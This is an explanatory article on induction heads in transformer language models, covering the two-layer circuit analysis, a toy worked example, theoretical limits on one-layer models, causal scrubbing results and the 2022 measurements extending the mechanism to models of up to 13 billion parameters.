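# Induction heads and the extrapolation of a mechanism from small transformers to large language models

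## What induction heads are and what was claimed about larger models

Induction heads are components of transformer language models, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a text repeats something that came earlier, an induction head attends to what followed the first time and makes the model more likely to continue the same way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named these heads in December 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which reverse-engineered models with no more than two layers. Three months later, many of the same researchers reported the same heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They also hypothesized that induction heads might account for most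 of what large models gain from the text in a prompt.

The second paper extends the first by inference, from networks small enough to reverse-engineer almost completely to networks that nobody could reverse-engineer at all. Researchers have been checking that inference ever since. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls induction heads arguably the best-studied mechanism in large language models.

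### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the 2022 models, "The Dursleys" is four tokens, the last of which is "leys". At every position, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Each position in the model has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is several hundred long in a small model and up to tens of thousands long in a large one. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every later component reads from it and adds its output to it. The stream carries information from earlier components to later ones but does no processing itself.

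A layer is one round of this reading and writing. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. In a standard transformer, each layer has an attention half, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, and an MLP half. At each position, an attention head gives that position and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Separate sets of parameters determine where a head attends and what it copies.

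The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half applies a nonlinear function to the numbers at each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. MLP layers have proved much harder to understand, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of the models they analysed. The networks they understood best are therefore "attention-only", unlike any large commercial model.

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. It is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over billions of tokens. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. By testing a series of checkpoints from one run, they can see when a head or an ability appeared.

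### The induction rule

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example from Olsson and colleagues. The current token is the second "cat". An induction head at that position attends to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The usual notation for the rule is

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

with "cat" as A and "sat" as B. Once "sat" is in place it becomes the new A, with "on" as the new B, and so the same head promotes the whole phrase "sat on the mat" one token at a time.

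Language models also store which tokens tend to follow which. "Obama" often follows "Barack", and a model can store this pairing in its weights because it appeared many times in the training text. An induction head can use a pairing that appears only in the current text. If a story introduces a character called Barack Marzipan, an induction head will make "Marzipan" a more likely prediction after the next "Barack", even if the two words never appeared together in training.

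This works because neither of the head's two steps depends on the particular pairing. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records which token came just before each position. The induction head's matching step compares the current token with those records, and its copying step passes on the token at the matching position. The two heads together make up an induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues add that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B, so the steps are not completely independent of the tokens involved. The rule helps only where the early part of a text is a fair guide to the later part.

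*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that induction heads are ordinary attention heads that learn this rule during standard training. Researchers therefore need a way to identify them among the hundreds or thousands of heads in a model.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. They run the model on a sequence of random tokens, followed by the same sequence again. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence ("prefix matching") and its output raises that token's probability ("copying"). In ordinary text, a head might attend to "sat" after "cat" simply because "sat" fits well next, with no repetition involved. Random tokens remove this possibility because none fits better than another, so only the repetition can guide the head.

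A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the correct token in this test. For example, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) repeats random strings of 50 tokens and averages over 1,000 of them, which gives each head a score between 0 and 1. Scores vary continuously across real heads, though Olsson and colleagues report a clear subset that scores far above chance.

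A behavioural test was practical because random tokens can be run through a model of any size. Reading a mechanism directly off the weights is feasible in small attention-only models but much harder in models with MLP layers. However, the test identifies heads only by their behaviour, so a head that passes may or may not perform the computation that Elhage and colleagues worked out in two-layer models.

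### Two senses of in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model uses the text in its prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two quite different ways.

One way is to look at how the loss falls as a text goes on. Fifty tokens into a novel, a model has little to go on. By the five-hundredth token the names, the setting and the style are all there in the context, and the next token is on average easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues turn this into a number:

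token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

If a model's average loss were 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference of 0.4 nats would mean that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but the 500th token is near the end of the team's 512-token excerpts, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear. The 2022 paper calls this quantity the "in-context learning score". The name "token-loss difference" comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who recommended it to avoid confusion with the other sense of "in-context learning".

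That other sense is few-shot learning, which means doing a task correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt test this by giving the model ten worked pairs and one query, and measuring how often it answers correctly. A prompt might list "sea → mer", "bread → pain" and some further pairs, then end with "dog →", where the correct answer is "chien". The word "chien" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the literal induction rule has nothing to copy. If induction heads help with a task like this, they must use some looser operation or supply something other than the answer.

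Olsson and colleagues said they meant the first sense, which they chose because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours and that few-shot learning had attracted more attention, but they expected the two to correlate on average.

Many later readers conflated few-shot accuracy with the token-loss difference, which caused much of the subsequent disagreement about induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on a different set of heads, function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples show. In all but the smaller models they tested, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. They think this mismatch accounts for much of the apparent conflict with earlier work. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026)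 reports the same pattern in three further models. The claim that "induction heads drive in-context learning" can therefore be roughly right about one measure and wrong about the other, so its meaning is unclear unless the measure is specified.

### Ablation and the phase change

Results like these come from ablation, which means removing a component's output from a trained model to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues set a head's contribution to the residual stream to zero. Yin and Steinhardt instead replace the head's output with its average over many prompts, because a zero can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

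If ablating a component lowers performance, the model was relying on that component at that checkpoint. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, ablating a finished model cannot establish that the formation of an induction circuit caused the ability to develop. To test that, researchers have to intervene during training.

Induction heads form abruptly, during a short stretch early in training that Olsson and colleagues call a "phase change". In the same stretch, the token-loss difference jumps and the loss curve shows a visible bump. They illustrate the change with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Over the phase change, the model became much better at predicting "leys" in a later mention of "The Dursleys". It also became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed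 "Mrs" both times before. The team notes that this is a single anecdote, but the mistake is exactly the one the induction rule would produce.

### What it means to extrapolate a mechanism

Most forecasts about larger models extrapolate a trend in behaviour. The best known use scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the losses of past training runs. These curves predict a planned model's final loss from its size and computing budget with reasonable accuracy. Such forecasts require no view of what happens inside the network because, as Biderman and colleagues observe, one can predict a property from a fitted curve "without understanding what drives it". Barez and colleagues add that the method fails for individual capabilities that appear suddenly.

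To extrapolate a mechanism, researchers first work out how a small model produces a behaviour, down to which heads attend where and what they copy. They then infer that a larger model produces the behaviour in the same way. This conclusion implies more than a trend line would, including what should happen when someone removes the heads in the larger model and what kinds of mistake, such as "Mrs Potter", that model should make.

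Extrapolating a mechanism can also fail when two models behave alike but produce the behaviour through different computations, which philosophers call multiple realizability. A curve would still fit the behaviour of both models well, but the inference about the mechanism would be false.

Claiming that a large model has the same mechanism as a small one first requires saying what "the same mechanism" means. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so a head in a two-layer model cannot be matched to one in a 40-layer model by layer and head number. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes that components of different models might correspond in function, in when they develop during training, in depth, in their relation to other components, or in the region they occupy in the space of possible weights. A finding can generalise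 in some of these respects but not others. Trott regards induction heads as particularly promising candidates for generalisation because they seem to correspond in several of these respects.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues first announced the extrapolation in cautious and vague terms, writing that a forthcoming paper would show the concept of induction heads to be "at least partially relevant" for much larger models. This could mean anything from such heads existing in those models to their producing most in-context learning. This section therefore separates four claims about larger models.

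| Claim | What it states | What kind of evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Heads that pass the repeated-random-token test exist | Prefix-matching and copying scores of individual heads |
| Timing | They form during the phase change | The same scores at successive checkpoints, set beside the loss curve |
| Contribution | They produce some of the model's in-context learning | Ablation, and training experiments that help or hinder the heads |
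| Majority | They produce most of it | Ablation measured against the total, and comparison with other mechanisms |

Each claim needs its own evidence, because establishing one doesn't establish the next. A large model could contain induction heads that formed late and gradually. Heads that formed on time could do very little, if another change in the network during the same period of training improved the use of context. Even if the heads did contribute, their contribution could be small. Olsson and colleagues made this last distinction by grading their evidence that the heads contribute "some" of the effect separately from their evidence that they contribute the "majority". They gave separate grades for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and large models.

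The majority claim carries two further burdens. It needs a total to be the majority of, which brings back the choice between token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy. It also reaches beyond literal copying. What the 2022 paper proposes is that large models contain circuits with the same or a similar mechanism that perform a fuzzy version of the rule,

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

where A* merely resembles A, and B* resembles B. In a text that gives an English sentence and then its French translation, A* and A could be the same word in the two languages, and so could B* and B. A head of this kind would help to translate word by word. A high score on random tokens shows only that a head can copy verbatim. To support the majority claim, researchers must also show that such heads do the looser matching, and that copying and looser matching together make up more than half of the total.

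## How the circuit works in a two-layer model

An attention-only transformer mostly multiplies by matrices and adds up the results. The main exception is the softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by the total, giving positive weights that sum to one. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply the matrices of a small model together and look for the induction circuit in the products. Their models typically had 768 numbers in the residual stream at each position and 12 heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. For simplicity, they ignored layer normalization, a rescaling step before each layer that mostly folds into the neighbouring weights.

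### Where a head attends and what it copies

Four matrices define an attention head. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position j, up to and including i, by W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives the attention weights A(i, j). The head then copies information from each position j through two further matrices, W_V and W_O:

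score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what attending to a position adds to the residual stream. One can study the two circuits separately. If one records a model's attention weights on a text and then reruns the model with those weights frozen, its output becomes a linear function of the tokens.

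In the first layer, the stream contains only the token itself, as a vector produced by the embedding matrix W_E. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these into predicted probabilities. Both circuits of a first-layer head can therefore be written as tables with one row and one column per token. The table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E lists how strongly each token attends to each other token, and W_U W_OV W_E lists how much each token, when attended to, raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest ones are often easy to interpret.

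In a one-layer model, these tables describe skip-trigrams, Elhage and colleagues' term for patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. One head might make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its two circuits are separate, so it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". The team frequently found errors like this. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and making them more likely. Unlike an induction head, such a head can use only pairings that the model learned in training.

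### K-composition

First-layer heads add their outputs to the residual stream before a second-layer head reads it. Those outputs can affect the second-layer head's queries, its keys or the values it copies, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the second-layer head attends. V-composition chains two copying operations, and it had little effect on the loss in their two-layer model.

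Induction heads in that model use K-composition. At each position j, a previous-token head adds a transformed copy of the token at position j−1. The induction head's key matrix reads this addition, so the key at j describes the token one place back. If t_i is a list with a 1 in the place of the token at position i and 0 everywhere else (a one-hot vector), the induction head's score gains the term

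t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction head) W_OV(previous-token head) W_E

W is again a table comparing every token with every other. If each token scores highest against itself, position j gets a high score when the token before it matches the current token. Position j is then just after the earlier occurrence of the current token, so the induction head attends to the token it should copy. Elhage and colleagues write this term as Id ⊗ A^(h−1) ⊗ W, where Id leaves the query in place, A^(h−1) moves the key by one position, and W compares the two.

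"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the minimal way to build an induction head as feeding the output of a previous-token head into a later head's keys. To see which heads were connected, the researchers measured the size of the product of two heads' matrices relative to the matrices themselves, then subtracted the amount expected for random matrices. Their published diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and no other composition. They later traced an error in that diagram to a bug in their matrix library. In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head is just as strong, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

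### A worked example

A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens can implement the whole circuit. The tokens "the", "cat", "sat" and the full stop have the one-hot vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), respectively. Given the prompt "the cat sat . the cat", the model should predict "sat".

Let the residual stream at each position have three blocks of four numbers. The embedding puts the current token's one-hot vector in block 1 and leaves the other two blocks at zero.

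In the first layer, the previous-token head attends only to the previous position and copies that position's block 1 into block 2 of the current position. At position 3, the stream changes from (0,0,1,0 | 0,0,0,0 | 0,0,0,0) to (0,0,1,0 | 0,1,0,0 | 0,0,0,0), which encodes that the current token is "sat" and the previous one is "cat". Position 1 has nothing before it, so the head attends to position 1 itself and copies "the" into block 2, which is harmless in this example.

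In the second layer, the induction head at position 6 uses block 1 as its query and block 2 of each position as the key, and multiplies their dot product by 5. Only position 3 has "cat" in block 2.

| Position | Token (block 1) | Recorded previous token (block 2) | Score from position 6 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | cat | the | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | sat | cat | 5 | 0.967 |
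| 4 | . | sat | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | the | . | 0 | 0.007 |
| 6 | cat | the | 0 | 0.007 |

The head then copies block 1 of every position into block 3 of position 6, in proportion to these weights, and multiplies the result by 4. Block 3 becomes roughly (0.05, 0.05, 3.87, 0.03). If the unembedding uses block 3 directly as the logits, the probability of "sat" is 0.94. Without the induction head, all four logits would be zero and each token would have a probability of 0.25, so the head lowers the loss on this token from 1.39 nats to 0.06.

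The table W is 5 times the identity matrix and the OV table is 4 times the identity, so no weight is specific to "cat" or "sat", and the same weights would complete any other repeated pair. A real head can only approximate these tables, because a 64-dimensional head can't distinguish 50,000 tokens perfectly.

Training can produce nearly the same structure. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions to label items using examples in the prompt. In the first layer's matrix, the dominant entries linked each position to the one before it. The second layer matched the query with the token retrieved by the first, and the output layer passed on the result. In a simplified version of the model, three numbers, one for the strength of each step, were enough for a working induction head.

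### Testing for matching and copying

In a model with a realistic vocabulary, the tables are too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying means. A positive eigenvalue of W corresponds to a combination that attracts attention from itself, which is matching.

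Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values turns this into a score. Both tables in the toy model score 1. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so it scores around zero. So does a table in which each token promotes the next one in the vocabulary list. For four tokens, its eigenvalues are 1, −1, i and −i, which sum to zero.

In the two-layer model, every induction head scored close to the maximum on both tests. This result is slightly circular, because the team had picked these heads partly for their strong K-composition. But strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favour copying.

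Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. For example, the two-token table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence that a head copies on average.

Olsson and colleagues later compared the eigenvalue measures with the behavioural tests on repeated random tokens and found that the two correlated well in small attention-only models. This supports using the behavioural tests as a substitute for reading the weights, at least in the kind of model where both are possible.

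### Why one layer is not enough

In the toy model, position 3 contains only "sat" before the first layer runs, with nothing to connect it to "cat". A head in a one-layer model could find the earlier "cat" at position 2, but it could copy only "cat" from there.

One-layer models sometimes imitate induction. The name "Ralph" is often one token when it follows a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph", which works because the single token already contains both parts. In a training experiment, Olsson and colleagues made induction possible in one layer by changing the architecture so that each key blends in the key before it.

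For an ordinary layer, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size required. In their version of the task, the model receives n tokens and must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of numerical precision solves this for sequences of length n over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

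h × m × p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. By contrast, two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and on the order of log n bits of precision, provided that the alphabet has no more than n symbols.

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one and can send only one message, so the message must contain at least k bits. They then build a sequence of 2k + 1 tokens, with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A transformer that solves the induction task will output the bit Bob wants at the final position.

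With one layer, each head's output at that position is a weighted average, and Alice can compress her share of it into one averaged vector and one total weight. For all heads, her message is roughly h × m × p bits. If that were much less than k, Alice and Bob would have used fewer bits than the limit allows. The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer has already mixed Bob's tokens into Alice's positions, much as a previous-token head does.

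The theorem holds for any query, key and value functions, any encoding of position, and any function applied at each position after the attention, so adding an MLP there doesn't help. It applies only to models that give the right answer on every possible sequence, so it doesn't rule out a small one-layer model that does well on most ordinary text.

The bound is also too weak to explain what Elhage and colleagues saw. Their one-layer models had 12 heads and 768 dimensions. The product of these is 9,216, which exceeds the models' context length of 2,048 tokens even before multiplying by the precision. The better explanation is the practical one, that a single layer has no convenient way to record what came before each token. Sanford and colleagues note that earlier researchers had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task, but succeeded with two layers.

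### How much two layers can do

Two layers with one head each are enough for the basic rule, and *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that they don't need MLPs. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to longer matches in the conditional k-gram model, which finds every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and predicts each possible next token in proportion to how often it followed them. With k = 1, this is the induction rule with counting.

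The theorem is that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent the conditional k-gram model for any k, provided it has relative position encodings, and MLPs and layer normalization between the attention layers. The residual stream has 6S + 3 dimensions for a vocabulary of S tokens. On the order of log T + k bits per parameter are enough to reduce the error to the order of 1/T for a text of length T. Earlier constructions needed either a third layer or a number of heads that grew with k.

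In the construction, the first head attends to the k tokens before each position with weights proportional to powers of three, producing a blend that preserves their order. From this, the MLP computes a second blend that adds the current token and drops the oldest. The second head compares the current position's second blend with the first blend at every earlier position, and attends most where the two match. It attends only to exact matches in the limit of infinitely large scores.

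This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The paper proves convergence only for k = 1, in a reduced model where most of the weights already have good values. It also reports that a two-layer model trained on sequences with k = 3 developed attention patterns like those in the construction. The construction's width is unrealistic for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 would require a residual stream of 300,003 numbers, roughly 400 times as many as the 2021 models had.

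### How complete the simple account is

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the same heads in its own two-layer attention-only models. Adam Scherlis described the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood replaced a head's attention pattern with one computed from a simple rule, and measured how much less the loss increased than when the head was ablated.

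For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token of the text, where these heads attend when they find no match. This recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, where an earlier "A B C" predicts "C" after a later "A B", recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the difference unexplained.

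This test checks where the heads attend, but not how they compute their attention patterns. A follow-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, checked both in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some paths through the model don't matter. Causal scrubbing feeds those paths information from an unrelated text, and if the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. The researchers looked only at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. They measured how much each hypothesis recovered of the gap between the normal loss on those tokens, 0.160, and the loss when the induction heads received an unrelated text, 0.213.

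| What the induction heads can use | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit: the previous-token head for keys, token embeddings for the rest | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
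| Also, for queries, heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some irregularities of the previous-token head, such as around quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple circuit recovers only about a third of the gap. These percentages aren't true fractions and can be negative, but their ranking is informative. Copying works much as the textbook account describes, but matching depends on much more than one previous-token head. This fits the corrected composition diagram, in which some induction heads also read from a head that attends several tokens back.

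According to the follow-up, some researchers who worked on the 2022 paper roughly guessed the 35% figure when Redwood described the experiment to them. Elhage and colleagues had already written that induction heads can be more complicated than the minimal version. The tests therefore don't refute the original analysis, but they mean that the two-head circuit is only the core of what these heads compute, even in the smallest models that have them, so the inference to larger models starts from an incomplete account of the small ones.

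### A second route in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This circuit uses Q-composition, which changes the query instead of the key.

In the toy prompt, a head in an earlier layer would attend from position 6 to the previous "cat", at position 2, and copy its position embedding, the vector that encodes "position 2". The induction head would then shift this embedding forward by one to form a query for position 3, attend there and copy "sat". Shifting is easy if the position embeddings are sinusoidal, because moving one place along is then a rotation, which a matrix can perform. Olsson and colleagues call this "pointer arithmetic".

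It requires position embeddings that a head can copy. GPT-2 adds them to the residual stream, where the OV circuit can copy them. Anthropic's models add them only when computing queries and keys. Their heads can therefore use position to decide where to attend but, as *Induction heads—illustrated* explains, can't move position information between tokens. The walkthrough notes that a model might in principle work out positions and copy those, though its author knew of no evidence that any does. Rotary attention, a popular way of encoding position, also keeps position embeddings out of the residual stream.

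Heads of both kinds would pass the test on repeated random tokens, so GPT-2 is a concrete case of multiple realizability. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at Redwood, complains that people who cite Anthropic's two papers don't always distinguish the mechanism from the behaviour. The eigenvalue test for matching can't always identify the mechanism either. It considers only K-composition with heads that attend to the previous token, so it could miss a head that relies on pointer arithmetic.

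### From the weights to larger models

The 2022 paper uses this analysis in the fifth of its six arguments to predict how induction heads help a model. If the weights show that a head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed, the head should help more as a text gets longer, because there are more occurrences to find. It should therefore contribute to the token-loss difference. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other apparent explanation for the large token-loss difference is simple copying, but one-layer models also have copying heads and don't show that large difference.

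Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. Each MLP includes a nonlinear step, so one can't get from the tokens to the attention scores by multiplying matrices alone. A head in a later layer might also match on almost anything an earlier MLP has computed. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that attention-only methods would cover less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

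Researchers can still compute the eigenvalue measure for matching in such models, but it includes only the simplest path, from the token embeddings through one earlier head. It can show that the minimal circuit is present, but not how much of the head's behaviour the circuit explains.

Newer methods get around part of this problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on reverse-engineering transformers, explained attention scores through pairs of features, which are patterns in the residual stream that a separately trained network picks out. HeadVis, a tool they presented there in 2026, does this for both the QK and OV circuits. One example is an induction head that responds to poetry. It matches loosely but copies literally, so all of the fuzziness is in the QK circuit. HeadVis thus directly shows a kind of head that was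 only speculation in the 2022 paper, but it starts from features already in the residual stream and doesn't explain how the MLPs produced them.

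## The 2022 measurements from two-layer models to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues could not identify induction heads from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they relied on indirect evidence. They compared this to how a neuroscientist might work out what part of a brain does by watching it develop or by studying patients with injuries to it. They took the same measurements on 34 transformers of different sizes at successive checkpoints and looked for changes that happened together.

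### The models and the tests

Two of the four model series contain small transformers with one to six layers, one series with MLPs and the other without. Anthropic trained them for this study on about 10 billion tokens each and saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints per model. The "full-scale" series contains six standard transformers that Anthropic also used in other projects. The smallest has 4 layers, 32 attention heads and 13 million parameters. The largest has 40 layers, 1,600 heads and 13 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings. The last series contains "smeared-key" models, whose modified architecture lets a single layer form induction heads. Anthropic also trained small models on a second dataset consisting only of internet books.

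The team measured the token-loss difference by running each small and full-scale checkpoint on the same 10,000 excerpts. They calculated the prefix-matching score by repeating a string of 25 random tokens four times and averaging over ten tests. A copying score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to with how much it raises the logits of the other tokens in the string.

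### Changes that coincide

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rises to about 0.4 nats and stays there until training ends. Before the rise, a model typically gives the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability late in an excerpt as early in it, compared with about 1.5 times after the rise.

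The jump does not depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens for the comparison. Before the jump, a model's predictions largely stop improving around the 50th token of a text, but after the jump they keep improving well past that point.

Heads with high prefix-matching scores and the bump in the loss curve appear in the same window. Loss curves normally flatten steadily during training, but during the phase change the curve briefly gets steeper, and Olsson and colleagues report that this happens nowhere else in training. The one-layer model has no bump, never forms induction heads and never gains much from context. Earlier scaling-law research found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same curve as deeper ones, and the team suggests that the lack of induction heads may be why.

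They also looked for changes in the overall pattern of a model's predictions. They represented each checkpoint by its losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different excerpt, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists of losses varied most. When training runs are plotted along these two directions, the paths of models with more than one layer turn sharply during the phase change. It is unclear what the two directions represent. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, said on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that he had "absolutely no idea". The turn is evidence that something important changes in the predictions, but it doesn't show that the change is induction.

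Olsson and colleagues say that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in the window. That requires a starting value below 0.1 nats, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would be only about 63% of the final value. The share is better read as an upper limit on the induction heads' contribution during the phase change, because it includes anything else the model learned in that period. Olsson and colleagues note that one might naively attribute all of it to the heads.

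The timing also varies more between models than the main figures suggest. In describing its small models, the team puts the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which barely overlaps with the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. (Some copies of the paper are missing the dash and read "13 billion", which is more tokens than the small models were trained on.) The heads and the token-loss difference change together within each small model, but "the same early point" is accurate across models only to within a factor of about two.

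Something outside the models could in principle have set off all these changes at once. The team found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain them, although the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside the small models' window. An unusual stretch of training text could also have caused the changes. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that models that shared a dataset saw its examples in the same order, so they would all have reached such a stretch at the same time. This explanation is unlikely because the small models trained only on books went through the same phase change. The team trained each model only once, so these data can't show how much the timing varies between runs that differ only in their random starting weights.

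### What 15 checkpoints can show

The small models' checkpoints are about 50 million tokens apart, so dozens of them fall within the phase change. For the full-scale models, Anthropic saved checkpoints at step numbers that double each time, which gives 14 or 15 per model over all of training.

This spacing leaves at most one checkpoint per full-scale model in the main window, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The checkpoint at 2,048 steps corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens. The next, at 4,096 steps, comes at about 4.3 billion, or possibly later in the two largest models, because Anthropic increased the number of tokens per step for those. The one after that is beyond 8 billion.

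Data like these can show that a large model lacked induction heads at one checkpoint and had them at the next, but not whether the heads formed suddenly or gradually over 2 billion tokens, or whether they formed before or after the token-loss difference rose. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence in timing is less surprising, and so weaker evidence, when there are only 15 points in time.

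This problem does not undermine the claim that the heads form early. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is perhaps the first 1% to 2% of a large model's training, and even a coarse series of checkpoints can show that the heads form that early. The abruptness of the change is well documented only in the small models.

### The same 0.4 nats at every size

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion parameters. It hardly changes over the rest of training, even though the models keep improving. This is odd because one would expect larger and better-trained models to make more use of earlier tokens.

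To check whether their choice of positions was responsible, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the last position of the full context, the 8,192nd, with the loss at various earlier positions. Every version of the measure varied only slightly between models, and the small models did slightly better on some.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of that advantage in the first ten tokens. According to Nanda's interview with AXRP, the 13-billion-parameter model is about 1.2 nats better per token than the 13-million-parameter one, and already about 1 nat better by the tenth token. After that, the two models improve by about the same amount.

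Suppose, for example, that the small model's loss falls from 3.9 nats at the 50th token to 3.5 at the 500th, and the large model's from 2.7 to 2.3. The small model's typical probability for the correct token then rises from 2% to 3%, and the large model's from 6.7% to 10%. The large model is far better throughout, and its probability rises by more percentage points, but both probabilities rise by a factor of about 1.5. The token-loss difference depends only on that factor, so it is 0.4 nats for both models.

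Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned more about the world and so need less information from the text. The information that remains is probably harder to extract, so the same 0.4 nats may be a greater achievement for a large model than for a small one. This makes a constant value less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the greater ability and the greater difficulty should cancel out so exactly. Olsson and colleagues also consider that the information available from context may overlap little with what a model learns in other ways, in which case it wouldn't get harder to extract as models grow.

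Nanda told AXRP that the result was still unexplained. He guessed that many of the ways only large models can use context, such as following complicated connections across a long text, matter for too few tokens to affect the average loss.

If that is right, the token-loss difference is a poor measure of the abilities that models gain with size. GPT-3 can do addition that smaller models can't, for example, yet the token-loss difference is the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Even if induction heads produced most of the token-loss difference at every size, they might have little to do with the forms of in-context learning that improve with size.

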